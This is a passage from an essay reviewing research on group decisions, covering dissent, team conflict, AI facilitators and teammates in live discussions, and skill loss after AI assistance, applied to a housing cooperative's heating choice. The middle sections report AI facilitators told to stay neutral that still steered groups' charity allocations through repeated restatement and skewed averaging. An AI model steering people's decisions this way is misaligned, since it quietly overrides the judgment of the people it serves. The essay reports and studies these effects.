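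The experiment may have contained too little disagreement to test the idea. Students didn't always prefer the candidate their information favoured, and by a later calculation, at most 15 of the 57 groups had the mix of preferences the researchers intended. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by asking people for their preferences first and using the answers to form the groups. Groups of three students had to choose unanimously which of four pilots an airline should hire.

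| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 |
| Facts scattered, all preferred the same wrong pilot | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Facts scattered, members disagreed and nobody was right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Facts scattered, members disagreed and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

In the groups that found the best pilot 26 per cent of the time, nobody had favoured him at first, yet these groups found him more often than groups that started out agreeing. A dissenter can therefore help a group even when she is wrong. Groups in which all three members disagreed did no better than groups split two to one, so one dissenter was enough.

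Disagreement seems to improve decisions by making people go through the evidence. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts. Groups that agreed talked for about 15 minutes and mentioned 54 per cent. In one group that agreed, the members announced their preferences, found they were the same and decided without mentioning any facts about the pilots.

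Longer discussion may not be enough to improve a group's decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point to other hidden-profile experiments in which groups discussed more without deciding significantly better. They think members also have to become less biased in what they discuss, and the groups that disagreed were less inclined to keep repeating familiar facts and facts that supported their own preferences. If the members of a group already agree, an extra hour of meeting will probably just lead them to repeat the four points about the boiler.

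Even so, when members disagreed but none of them favoured the right pilot at first, about three quarters of groups still chose the wrong one. Every group with all the facts chose correctly. For a question like this, giving everyone the facts beforehand works much better than relying on someone to dissent. This supports making group decisions easier, because a tool that collects and circulates what each member knows could make some arguments unnecessary. But the tool can only circulate what members tell it, and the woman in flat 9 may not realise that her two facts about heat pumps are new to the others until somebody says something she knows to be false.

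The experiment was also harder than most committee work in one respect, because the researchers took away the information sheets, so people had to rely on memory. The cooperative's members can keep the installers' quotes in front of them, and they know one another, which may also help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve and found that strangers were most likely to name the right suspect when everyone had the same clues. When members held different clues, groups that included people who knew each other did best, because they pooled information while strangers just added up opinions.

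### Appointing someone to disagree

A group that agrees too easily can ask somebody to argue the other side. In *devil's advocacy*, a member or subgroup attacks the favoured plan. In *dialectical inquiry*, the critics also propose a rival plan. Researchers have compared both with a consensus approach, in which members discuss the problem and look for a plan they can all accept.

Structured disagreement has usually produced better decisions in these comparisons. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) tried to explain why in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made significantly better recommendations than their members' individual average. Consensus groups didn't, so meeting did little to improve the quality of their recommendations. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical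 inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, add that earlier research found both methods better than relying on an expert's plan without challenging it, as a cooperative does when it adopts its installer's proposal unexamined.

Disagreement may cause bad feeling even when it improves a decision. *Uncovering hidden profiles*, a study in which groups had to pool scattered facts, found that devil's advocacy groups chose better than groups left to talk freely but had more emotional conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. The findings on satisfaction are mixed. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers ran simulated companies, and those using dialectical inquiry were the most satisfied, but earlier experiments had found otherwise.

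The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that assigning someone to dissent produces the benefits of real dissent. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes an experiment in which people considered how much to pay an accident victim. Four people sat at a partitioned table and communicated by computer, but the researchers had scripted every message they received. Everyone initially favoured low compensation. Some participants then read arguments for a much higher sum from someone who seemed to believe them, while others read the same arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

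People who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more thoughts of their own and weighed both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons to support their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tried to make the role-playing as realistic as possible. In one version, everybody knew that the devil's advocate really held the view she was arguing. She used the same words as the sincere dissenter and differed only in having been asked to play the part. Even then, participants came up with more and better solutions to a management problem only after sincere dissent.

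Nemeth argues that people treat a role-player differently because they can't change the role-player's mind. (The same would presumably apply to an AI system told to play devil's advocate.) A sincere dissenter also takes a social risk by speaking, which makes listeners consider that they might be wrong.

These results are compatible with the finding that devil's advocacy beats consensus, because Nemeth measured the thoughts and solutions that individuals wrote down after reading a script, whereas Schweiger and Sandberg judged the recommendations that groups made after discussion. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that techniques such as devil's advocacy may help partly by structuring the discussion. If so, an appointed critic could improve a group's decision without making anyone more open-minded.

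The effort people put into arguing the other side may also matter. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth praises the investment firm Finchwood Capital, where staff choose a stock and then spend several days writing pages on why the choice is wrong. She calls this about as close to real dissent as a firm can get without a dissenter. This is one firm's practice, not an experiment, but it suggests that ten minutes of playing devil's advocate is a poor test of whether arguing the other side helps.

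The cooperative doesn't need to appoint anyone to disagree, because 10 of its members already object, but the other 30 may not listen to them. Nemeth told Schlitz that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90 per cent of the time, so a meeting that opens with a show of hands has often nearly decided already. The figure doesn't prove that jurors ignore the minority, because first-ballot majorities may usually be right.

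### Conflict in working teams

Researchers who study real teams have a much less favourable view of disagreement. They usually ask members how much conflict they have experienced and compare the answers with the team's performance. They distinguish *task conflict*, about the content and goals of the work, from *relationship conflict*, which is personal, and *process conflict*, about how to do the work and who should do it. More recent studies add *status conflict*, about members' standing in the group.

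In 2003, De Dreu and Weingart combined 25 samples and found a correlation of −0.23 between task conflict and performance, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 would mean that teams with more conflict always did worse. This surprised people who had expected task conflict to help. Nine years later, de Wit, Greer and Jehn found almost no relationship across far more studies. Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, have since combined 268 samples, and their average is slightly negative again.

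| Kind of conflict | Correlation with performance, de Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012) | Correlation with performance, Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Relationship | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| Process | −0.15 | −0.33 |
| Status | Not included | −0.38 |

A correlation of −0.09 means that task conflict accounts for less than 1 per cent of the differences in performance between teams, so on average it hardly matters. But Yuan and colleagues estimate that the correlation lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80 per cent of settings, so arguing about the work goes with clearly better results in some settings and much worse results in others.

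How performance is measured explains part of this. De Wit's *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (2013), which includes the 2012 meta-analysis, reports that task conflict was more favorably related to performance in studies that measured decision quality or financial results than in studies of overall performance. Yuan and colleagues also found the most negative relationship for general effectiveness. That makes sense, because a team that argues may choose well and still finish late. Decision quality is the more relevant measure for the cooperative, which has to choose a heating system, not build one.

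Both meta-analyses also found that task conflict did more harm, or less good, where it went together with relationship conflict. Yuan and colleagues report correlations of 0.49 to 0.79 among the kinds of conflict, so teams that argue about the work often quarrel about other things as well. A member who hears "your figures are wrong" may take it as "you're incompetent". The cooperative's norm of criticising the budget and not the treasurer is meant to keep the two kinds of conflict apart.

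Findings about senior managers are less consistent. De Wit found better results from task conflict in top management teams, but Yuan and colleagues found no noticeable difference. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, a 2017 meta-analysis, concluded that firms hadn't yet gained value from differences of opinion among their top managers.

Team performance is also related to how members handle disagreement. DeChurch (2013) combined 45 samples covering 3,218 teams and found that how members handled conflict explained 13 per cent of the variation in performance beyond what was explained by how much task and relationship conflict they had. Some ways of handling conflict helped performance and others harmed it.

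The figures for process conflict are a problem for people who want to preserve friction so that members learn to govern themselves. They think members need experience deciding who chairs, who drafts and how long each item gets, but teams that fight over such things tend to perform badly. Members can practise running a meeting without fighting over it, but a group that is still learning will probably have more of these disputes than one that lets software set the agenda, and it shouldn't expect the disputes to improve its decisions.

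These correlations don't show that conflict caused the poor performance. People in a failing team have more to quarrel about, and they may remember more quarrels because they know it is failing. Yuan and colleagues found that task conflict had a more negative relationship with performance when members rated their own team's performance, and when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time, as one would expect if hindsight explained some of the relationship. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raise the same objection to surveys that appear to favour dissent.

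The surveys and the hidden-profile experiments also measure different things. In the pilot experiment, dissent meant that students had ticked different names on a form before they met for half an hour. In the surveys, conflict means that people who work together report disagreement. Both kinds of evidence apply to the cooperative's members, because they hold different opinions about the boiler and will still live in the same building next year.

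### Getting the benefit with less argument

Some methods bring out what members know without requiring anyone to win an argument. In the *nominal group technique*, members silently write down their ideas, then take turns reading out one idea at a time while somebody lists them. The group discusses the list to clarify it, and each member ranks the items privately. The Decision Lab's *Guiding Effective Group Decision-Making Strategies* recommends a light version because it collects independent contributions and protects people's speaking time.

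The technique removes several kinds of friction. Nobody has to interrupt to be heard, and a confident treasurer can't set the direction in the first two minutes. Members still have to form a view before hearing anyone else's, and much of the technique's value probably comes from that. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* notes that people are more likely to mention facts only they know if somebody tells them to recall relevant information before the meeting. In the heating committee, ten minutes of silent writing might produce all six of the scattered heat-pump points.

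Hidden-profile research suggests that the members should write down facts and reasons before their votes. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues say that groups tend to start bargaining over their initial preferences instead of examining the evidence. The committee's bargaining would end at once because all three members prefer the boiler. An early opinion map could have the same effect if members took it as a provisional result.

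The evidence for the nominal group technique as a whole is weaker than its popularity suggests. Studies comparing it with brainstorming, ordinary discussion and other methods produced inconsistent results, and few compared it with methods that deliberately create conflict.

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers built *group decision support systems*, which ran a similar procedure on networked computers. Members typed their ideas at the same time, often anonymously, so nobody had to wait for a turn. They then sorted the ideas and voted. In a 40-minute session, 40 people who take turns speaking get one minute each, but all of them can type for the full 40 minutes. The difficulty is that somebody then has to read what they wrote.

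Group support systems could help people pool information. Lam and Schaubroeck found in 2000 that groups using one were better at finding the best option in a hidden profile than groups talking face to face, especially when members had disagreed beforehand. The software seems to have helped people make use of their disagreement. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite Mennecke's 1997 experiment with a group support system, among others, to show that fuller discussion can leave decision quality unchanged.

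Structured conflict also seems to lose some of its advantage when groups work online. *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* followed online groups over several sessions. Those using dialectical inquiry made no better decisions than those seeking consensus, although they thought they had examined the problem more deeply. An association that judges a tool by asking members whether the discussion felt thorough could easily be misled.

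After group members air their differences, they still have to integrate their views. In an experiment with 48 groups of four students, reported in *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues found that dissent led groups to distinguish more perspectives, and that recapitulating the discussion step by step helped them connect those perspectives. A chair could pause every 15 minutes to ask what the group has established so far. This adds a little friction, but it takes little effort and seems to do some good.

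### Which friction is worth the time

The friction most worth keeping for good decisions is the effort of finding out what other members know. Groups do best when everyone has all the facts, so when the facts are scattered among members, someone has to gather them. Sincere disagreement gives members a reason to look. Forming a judgement before hearing the others helps to protect that disagreement, because a member who has already written "the survey is wrong" is less likely to drop the point when she sees 30 hands go up.

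There is no comparable case for waiting to speak, sitting through repetition or putting up with a member who dominates. Almost every summary of the research links personal quarrels and struggles over status to worse performance. A timer or a silent writing period that reduces them does not make the cooperative's decisions worse, though it may give members less practice at handling difficult people.

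Advocates of ease are therefore right that much of what makes meetings unpleasant does not help groups decide well. But early agreement is not a reliable sign that a group is ready to vote. In the pilot-selection experiment, groups that started out agreeing nearly always chose badly, even after discussing the candidates. If a tool had accurately told those groups that they agreed, nearly all of them would still have hired the wrong pilot.

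The evidence covers only part of the cooperative's problem. In the hidden-profile experiments, one candidate was the best choice, so the results are relevant to whether the boiler needs replacing but much less to who should pay, which is the kind of conflict between values that Berlin described. Knowing more facts, such as what a hardship fund would cost each flat, would help with that question too but wouldn't settle it.

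## What changes in a discussion when an AI joins

Since 2025, researchers have run experiments in which an AI takes part in live discussions between people. In one of the largest, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 participants divided $7,200 of real money among nine charities.

### An AI facilitator in a five-minute discussion

Groups of three participants completed three rounds, with three charities per round. In each round, members divided the budget privately, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then divided it privately again. The researchers scored agreement from 0 to 100 by how similar the three divisions were. Groups that agreed more had more influence over where the money went, so members had a reason to converge.

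One experiment, with 204 participants, compared three AI models that had only brief instructions to help the group agree. The other, with 675, compared two styles of AI facilitator with no facilitator. The summarising AI mostly recapped what people had said, while the questioning AI asked a question when it detected a problem, such as a silent member or agreement without reasons. Each group did one round with each AI and one without AI, in random order.

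| Average per round | No AI | Summarising AI | Questioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement (points) | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Agreement after discussion (0–100) | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither AI made a significant difference to agreement, but there was little room for improvement because the median score without AI was already 100 after the discussion. Everyone had the same information about the charities, and few people had much reason to keep disagreeing. The cooperative's members would start much further apart on charges, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can't help them agree.

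It also doesn't show how AI compares with a human facilitator, because no group had one. Parisi and colleagues argue that hardly anyone would hire a professional for a five-minute meeting. That is a fair point about a quick committee vote, but less so about the cooperative's main meeting on the heating.

Participants nonetheless preferred the rounds with AI. People who said they cared how the money was divided were especially unlikely to prefer the rounds without it. The participants who preferred no AI mostly said that their group already agreed, and some complained that the AI interrupted their thinking.

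### How restating a proposal can steer a group

The AI facilitators changed how groups divided money among three charities. On average, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the questioning AI than with no AI, and 3.8 points less with the summarising AI. The 5.5-point difference is about a sixth of an equal one-third share. The researchers had instructed both AIs to stay neutral and not to introduce ideas.

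Parisi and colleagues think much of this steering came from repetition. The AIs often restated a split somebody had proposed, which could turn an unusual suggestion into the group's reference point.

One transcript from the comparison of models shows how this might happen. Three people were dividing money between two animal charities and one for orphans. One suggested 40 per cent for each animal charity and 20 for the orphans. Another had given the orphans nothing, but said "I can definitely change". The AI restated both splits and asked whether the group was "firm on focusing solely on animal welfare". The first person then offered to go up to 50 per cent for each animal charity. The AI asked whether everyone would be comfortable with that, and kept asking until all three had said yes. It took them under three minutes to agree to give the orphans nothing, and they had more than two minutes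 left to talk.

The AI did invite someone to argue for giving the orphans a small share. All three people had favoured animals from the start, so they might have reached the same result without the AI. But the person who proposed the most extreme split was openly willing to drop it, and the AI's questions made that split the proposal that others had to argue against.

In another transcript, an AI accidentally steered the group in a different way. It repeatedly averaged the members' proposals and asked them to accept the result. When someone accepted, the AI replaced that person's own figures with the accepted average in its next calculation. One participant had proposed 50 per cent for a rainforest charity and then accepted an average of 23 per cent. The next average was 21 per cent, but it would have been 30 per cent if the AI had kept using the original 50. The participant who compromised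 therefore lost influence to someone who had held out for giving the rainforest nothing.

Suppose three members of the cooperative are discussing a hardship fund. One proposes £2,000, another proposes £3,000, and a third wonders aloud about £10,000. A summary that reads "suggestions range from £2,000 to £10,000" is accurate, but it gives a passing thought as much prominence as the two firm proposals and makes £6,000 look like the middle. A human chair could make the same mistake, but one widely used AI model could make it in thousands of meetings.

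The evidence that allocations changed is stronger than the evidence about why. Parisi and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two AIs, some differences would appear by chance, but the shift for the Global Fund for Women was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. The AIs' repetition of unusual proposals doesn't explain why this charity in particular lost money under both AIs. Researchers could test this explanation by having an AI restate a randomly chosen proposal and measuring whether the group moves towards it.

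### Feeling included and taking part

People who preferred an AI facilitator often said it made the discussion more inclusive. This reason appeared in 90 explanations from those who preferred the summarising AI and 106 from those who preferred the questioning AI. Yet with AI, messages were spread no more evenly among members, and average ratings of feeling heard were no higher. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

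That phrase may be a little harsh. The explanations came from people who liked the AI, while the ratings came from everyone, so the two needn't match. Someone can also reasonably feel included because the AI acknowledged her point, even if she typed no more than before, and message counts don't measure whether other members took her ideas seriously. But an association that adopted an AI facilitator to get quiet members talking would be wrong to treat praise for the AI's inclusiveness as evidence that it had worked.

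The AIs also wrote a lot. The summarising AI wrote an average of 186 words per round, while the three people together wrote 128. In the comparison of models, Google's Gemini wrote 539 words to the humans' 116. People can skim long messages in a chat window, but reading 539 words aloud would take about four minutes of a five-minute meeting.

### When members know different things

AI facilitation has worked better where members had something to learn from each other. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task that required choosing the best of three candidates for a university job. Of the ten facts about each candidate, all three members knew four, and each knew two that the others didn't. The members' information pointed to different candidates, so they had to pool it to find the right one.

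A third of the groups had an AI that posted messages everyone could see, a third had a private AI assistant for each member, and a third had no AI. After each message, a language model scored three possible responses from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or arguing for another candidate. The AI sent the best response if it scored above 70. It had access only to the members' messages, not to the candidates' ratings.

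All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (33 per cent), compared with 26 of the 46 groups with a shared AI and 26 of the 46 with private assistants (57 per cent each). Groups with the shared AI mentioned more of the six scattered facts about the right candidate than groups without AI, but still fewer than half on average (2.3 compared with 1.7).

Part of the improvement may have come from persuading the last member to agree. The researchers counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Groups with private assistants became more accurate without sharing significantly more of the scattered facts, which fits this explanation. Making groups unanimous could do harm when the majority is wrong.

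More time might also have helped. In the pilot-selection experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, most groups with a dissenter who was right succeeded without an AI, but they talked for much longer than the five-minute minimum that Córdova and colleagues set. The tasks differed in other ways, so this comparison is rough, but a group with half an hour to talk may gain less from an AI.

As in the charity experiment, contributions were no more equal with AI than without it, even though the AI prompted quiet members. Participants preferred the shared AI to the private assistants on almost every question. One person with a private assistant disliked that it "had different responses for every group member". Zoom's plan to suggest answers privately during meetings could draw the same complaint.

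In an earlier experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, which Córdova and colleagues cite, AI facilitation led groups to share more information but didn't reliably make their decisions more accurate. The newer experiment may have had a better result because its AI targeted three known problems and chose when to speak, but that result comes from a single experiment with one task.

### AI that gives people more to do

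AI can also add work to a discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that questioned people before they met. The researchers put 1,173 people in the United States into 391 groups of three, and each group discussed one contested policy, such as police use of live facial recognition.

Before their discussions, some participants talked to the chatbot for seven minutes. It asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone on the other side might reason. Others answered the same questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. All the participants then held the discussions by text, without AI.

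The researchers scored the discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, which measures how well people justify their claims, respect counterarguments and look for common ground. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, so about 62 per cent of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group. The chatbot groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups whose members had reflected alone.

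Reflecting alone didn't detectably improve the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than watching the video did. One likely reason is that people thinking by themselves mostly collect arguments for what they already believe. The chatbot kept asking users about the other side, and they reported more empathy for opponents than people who had reflected alone did.

The chatbot's advantage over the video was 0.38 standard deviations in groups whose members disagreed at the start, but it made no difference in groups without opposing views. The whole cooperative, which is divided over the increase, might therefore benefit. The three-person committee whose members all prefer a gas boiler probably wouldn't, although it badly needs someone to question that preference.

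The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores might have favoured a style of argument that the chatbot's questions encouraged. Li and colleagues compared these scores with another model's and had people check 108 messages, which makes a serious error less likely but doesn't rule out this bias. They measured the quality of the discussions but not of any decisions.

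Most differences in attitudes between the three sets of participants faded after the discussion, and people's opinions changed by about the same amount overall. Chatbot users changed their minds earlier, with 30 per cent revising their rating of the policy before the discussion began, compared with 17 per cent of those who watched the video. These results offer some reassurance that the chatbot wasn't pushing people towards a particular view.

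If all 40 members of the cooperative talked to such a chatbot for seven minutes each, it would take almost five hours of their combined time. But they would think harder before they talked to each other.

*Beyond Moderation* describes *Dynamic Deliberation*, a method developed at Stanford in which an AI drafts a consensus statement between rounds of discussion, participants vote on the draft, and the AI suggests what to discuss next. Participants had more nuanced conversations and preferred them. The effects were strongest among people who began with the most extreme views.

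Sending people back to argue about a draft partly answers the objection that the Habermas Machine's users never talk to each other. But whoever proposes the next topic has some control over the agenda. The Stanford AI looks for topics that would extend an emerging consensus. In the cooperative, it might send members back to discuss how to phase in the increase, but never whether people on low incomes should pay less.

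### Objecting through an AI

The cooperative's 10 opponents can support each other, but a junior employee facing three managers may have no allies. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 96 Korean participants in 24 groups. They randomly assigned three "seniors" and one "junior" in each group. They encouraged the seniors to favour safe choices and the junior to favour bold ones, and told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation.

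Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, the AI challenged the majority with its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In the other 12, the junior could also privately send objections to the AI. The AI reworded them and posted them as its own, and the seniors didn't know this was possible.

| Juniors' average | No AI | AI makes counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's objections |
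|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

When the AI made its own counterarguments, juniors felt less marginalised and had a better experience, though they felt no safer about disagreeing. One said the AI's dissent made them feel less alone in standing out from the group.

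Having the AI relay juniors' objections was meant to protect them, but it made them feel less safe. Some had expected their argument to carry more weight if it came from the AI, and then watched the seniors ignore it. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the conversation might have moved on.

Lee and colleagues report that relaying increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors typed more characters without sending more messages, and the increase was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The statistical evidence for the fall in psychological safety is much stronger, although it comes from only 12 juniors.

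Nemeth found that sincere dissent stimulates more thought than assigned dissent, which suggests why relaying might backfire. The relay made a junior's sincere objection look like a routine challenge from a machine. If the pensioner in the cooperative used such a tool to say that she can't afford the increase, the treasurer could dismiss her objection without realising it came from a neighbour.

Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80 per cent of the time, and the AI's counterarguments did little to change this. They mainly improved how juniors felt about the process. That has some value, but an employer could also use such a tool to make people more content with decisions they have no real power over.

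### AI as a teammate

Some researchers have made the AI an ordinary team member. In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), Nixon and colleagues gave students 18 minutes to discuss a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. They compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Graffius (2026) reports in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* that the AI talked more than anyone else but contributed the least new information. Students who worked with it were less responsive to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status.

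Graffius points out that this is a small experiment with an important flaw. The teams with AI had two people and the others had three, so the number of people could explain some of the difference. The researchers also used only one fairly basic model with one fixed personality. Students felt less valued in teams where the AI dominated more, but the researchers didn't vary how much it talked, so they can't say its talking caused the feeling. The results are a reason to worry about a talkative AI with little to add, but they don't show that every AI teammate would have the same effect.

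In a much larger experiment, *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly gave 2,234 people either a human or an AI partner and had them create advertisements for a think tank's report. People with an AI partner sent 56 per cent more messages, and a larger share of them concerned the task. In human pairs, a larger share of messages were social and emotional, such as apologies for being away to get coffee.

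People with AI partners each produced 50 per cent more advertisements and made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text themselves. Independent raters rated their text higher and their images lower. Their advertisements were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. This field test did not measure how the teams worked together.

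Human pairs who made more small talk produced more advertisements, whereas people who made more small talk with an AI produced worse ones. It makes sense to skip small talk with software, but each AI team had only one human, so the experiment can't show whether two people would make less small talk with each other if an AI joined them. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) is more relevant to that question. As Córdova and colleagues summarise it, AI can change how people communicate with one another and what a team pays attention to.

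AI might also reduce the number of discussions people have. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a field experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems, alone or with a colleague, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. A manager could reasonably conclude that the second person was unnecessary. Similarly, the cooperative's treasurer could write the heating plan with a chatbot and cancel the committee. The plan might be just as good, but the other members would have had no part in making it and would know less about the reasons for it.

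### How groups do after the AI has gone

None of these experiments tested how well a group made decisions weeks or months after it stopped using AI. Parisi and colleagues' results allow a short-term comparison, because some groups did their round without AI first and others did it last. Agreement rose by 7.1 points in the unaided rounds that came first and by 7.7 points in those that followed two rounds with an AI, so groups showed no sign of getting worse at agreeing. But they had spent only about ten minutes with an AI facilitator, and no group did all three rounds without AI, so practice at the task could have hidden a small decline.

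Li and colleagues' participants also held their discussions without AI, so the benefit of the chatbot's questions lasted at least through the next conversation. Nobody checked whether participants asked themselves similar questions before a later conversation.

*Out of sync* (2026) covers a longer period, five weeks with an AI teammate. It found that people could rate the AI as unhelpful while their view of the team's collaboration improved. This is a reason not to judge a team by what its members think of the software, but their better opinion of the team isn't evidence that they could run it without the AI.

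Córdova and colleagues warn that groups could get used to AI facilitation and lose some of their ability to organise themselves. Their experiment couldn't detect this because the participants were strangers who met once, in a text chat. Testing the same groups again a month later wouldn't have helped much, since they had no experienced chair who might get out of practice and no member whose expertise the others relied on and might stop asking for.

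## Whether people lose skills that AI exercises for them

Researchers know more about how losing access to an AI affects individuals than about how it affects groups. The results are easy to misread because people use "deskilling" to mean several different things. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, distinguishes deskilling, in which an ability declines through disuse, from never-skilling, in which a person never acquires it. People can also keep an ability but put less effort into using it.

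In the cooperative, a member who has chaired meetings for ten years might get worse at it after leaving the job to software for two years. A member who moved in last spring might never learn to chair. A third member might be able to work out a compromise but call for a vote after five minutes because she is used to seeing a draft in seconds. She may only need a reason to keep trying, whereas the newcomer needs teaching.

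Tsim and colleagues also describe mis-skilling, in which someone learns a flawed version of a skill and believes it is correct. For example, a new chair who has only watched an AI average people's proposals might conclude that chairing means finding the midpoint.

### Fractions and reading after the AI has gone

The best causal evidence comes from three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), in which about half of 1,222 people in the United States were randomly given an AI assistant. In two experiments, people solved fraction problems, some as simple as 5/6 − 1/3 and others with three steps. In the third, they answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a university entrance test.

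The assistant, GPT-5, had each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After participants had worked through most of the problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more. The session lasted about 15 minutes. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping a problem as a sign of giving up.

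| Last three problems, without AI | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with an assistant could solve three by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they tested everyone beforehand instead. The gap fell to 6 points (0.20 standard deviations), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the reading experiment, which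 also had a test beforehand, the gap was 0.42 standard deviations and the difference in skipping was significant.

These experiments don't show the loss of an established skill, since people don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. People without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 similar problems, and many of those with AI hadn't, so part of the gap comes from missed practice. The rest may come from lower effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that after a run of instant answers, working unaided feels slower and harder. They tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day. Their participants also earned the same whatever they answered, while members of a cooperative who will pay the new charge have more reason to persist.

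How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems on their own. The 27 per cent who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI, and skipped fewer problems than those who asked for answers. These groups had done about equally well on the problems beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

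### Thinking before asking

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what people do while help is available. They had 124 people solve logic puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed one object's position and lost the participant a fraction of a point. The researchers randomly varied the size of this penalty.

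All three groups got faster. The average gain was 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute for people without AI, 1.66 for people whose AI help was hard to get, and 1.32 for people whose AI help was easy to get. We would expect this order if easy help hinders learning, but the differences were small enough that chance could plausibly explain them.

Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of their time thinking alone before asking for help improved more. The number of requests they made did not predict improvement once the researchers accounted for initial ability. Each extra minute of independent work, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers in the final phase. The effect is small and, like the finding about hints, doesn't come from random assignment. Still, it suggests a simple precaution for the cooperative's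 members, who could write down their own view of the heating plan before they open the AI's summary.

When the researchers in the puzzle study predicted people's final performance from how they had done while AI was available, they overestimated the people who had used it and underestimated those who hadn't. Anyone who judges a group by its AI-assisted meetings could make the same mistake.

Never-skilling is easiest to study when no one has the skill at the start. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50 per cent for those who had AI and 67 per cent for those who didn't. People with AI finished the tasks about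 two minutes sooner, which wasn't a statistically significant difference.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. Group members who have never negotiated a compromise may likewise miss what a fluent draft leaves out.

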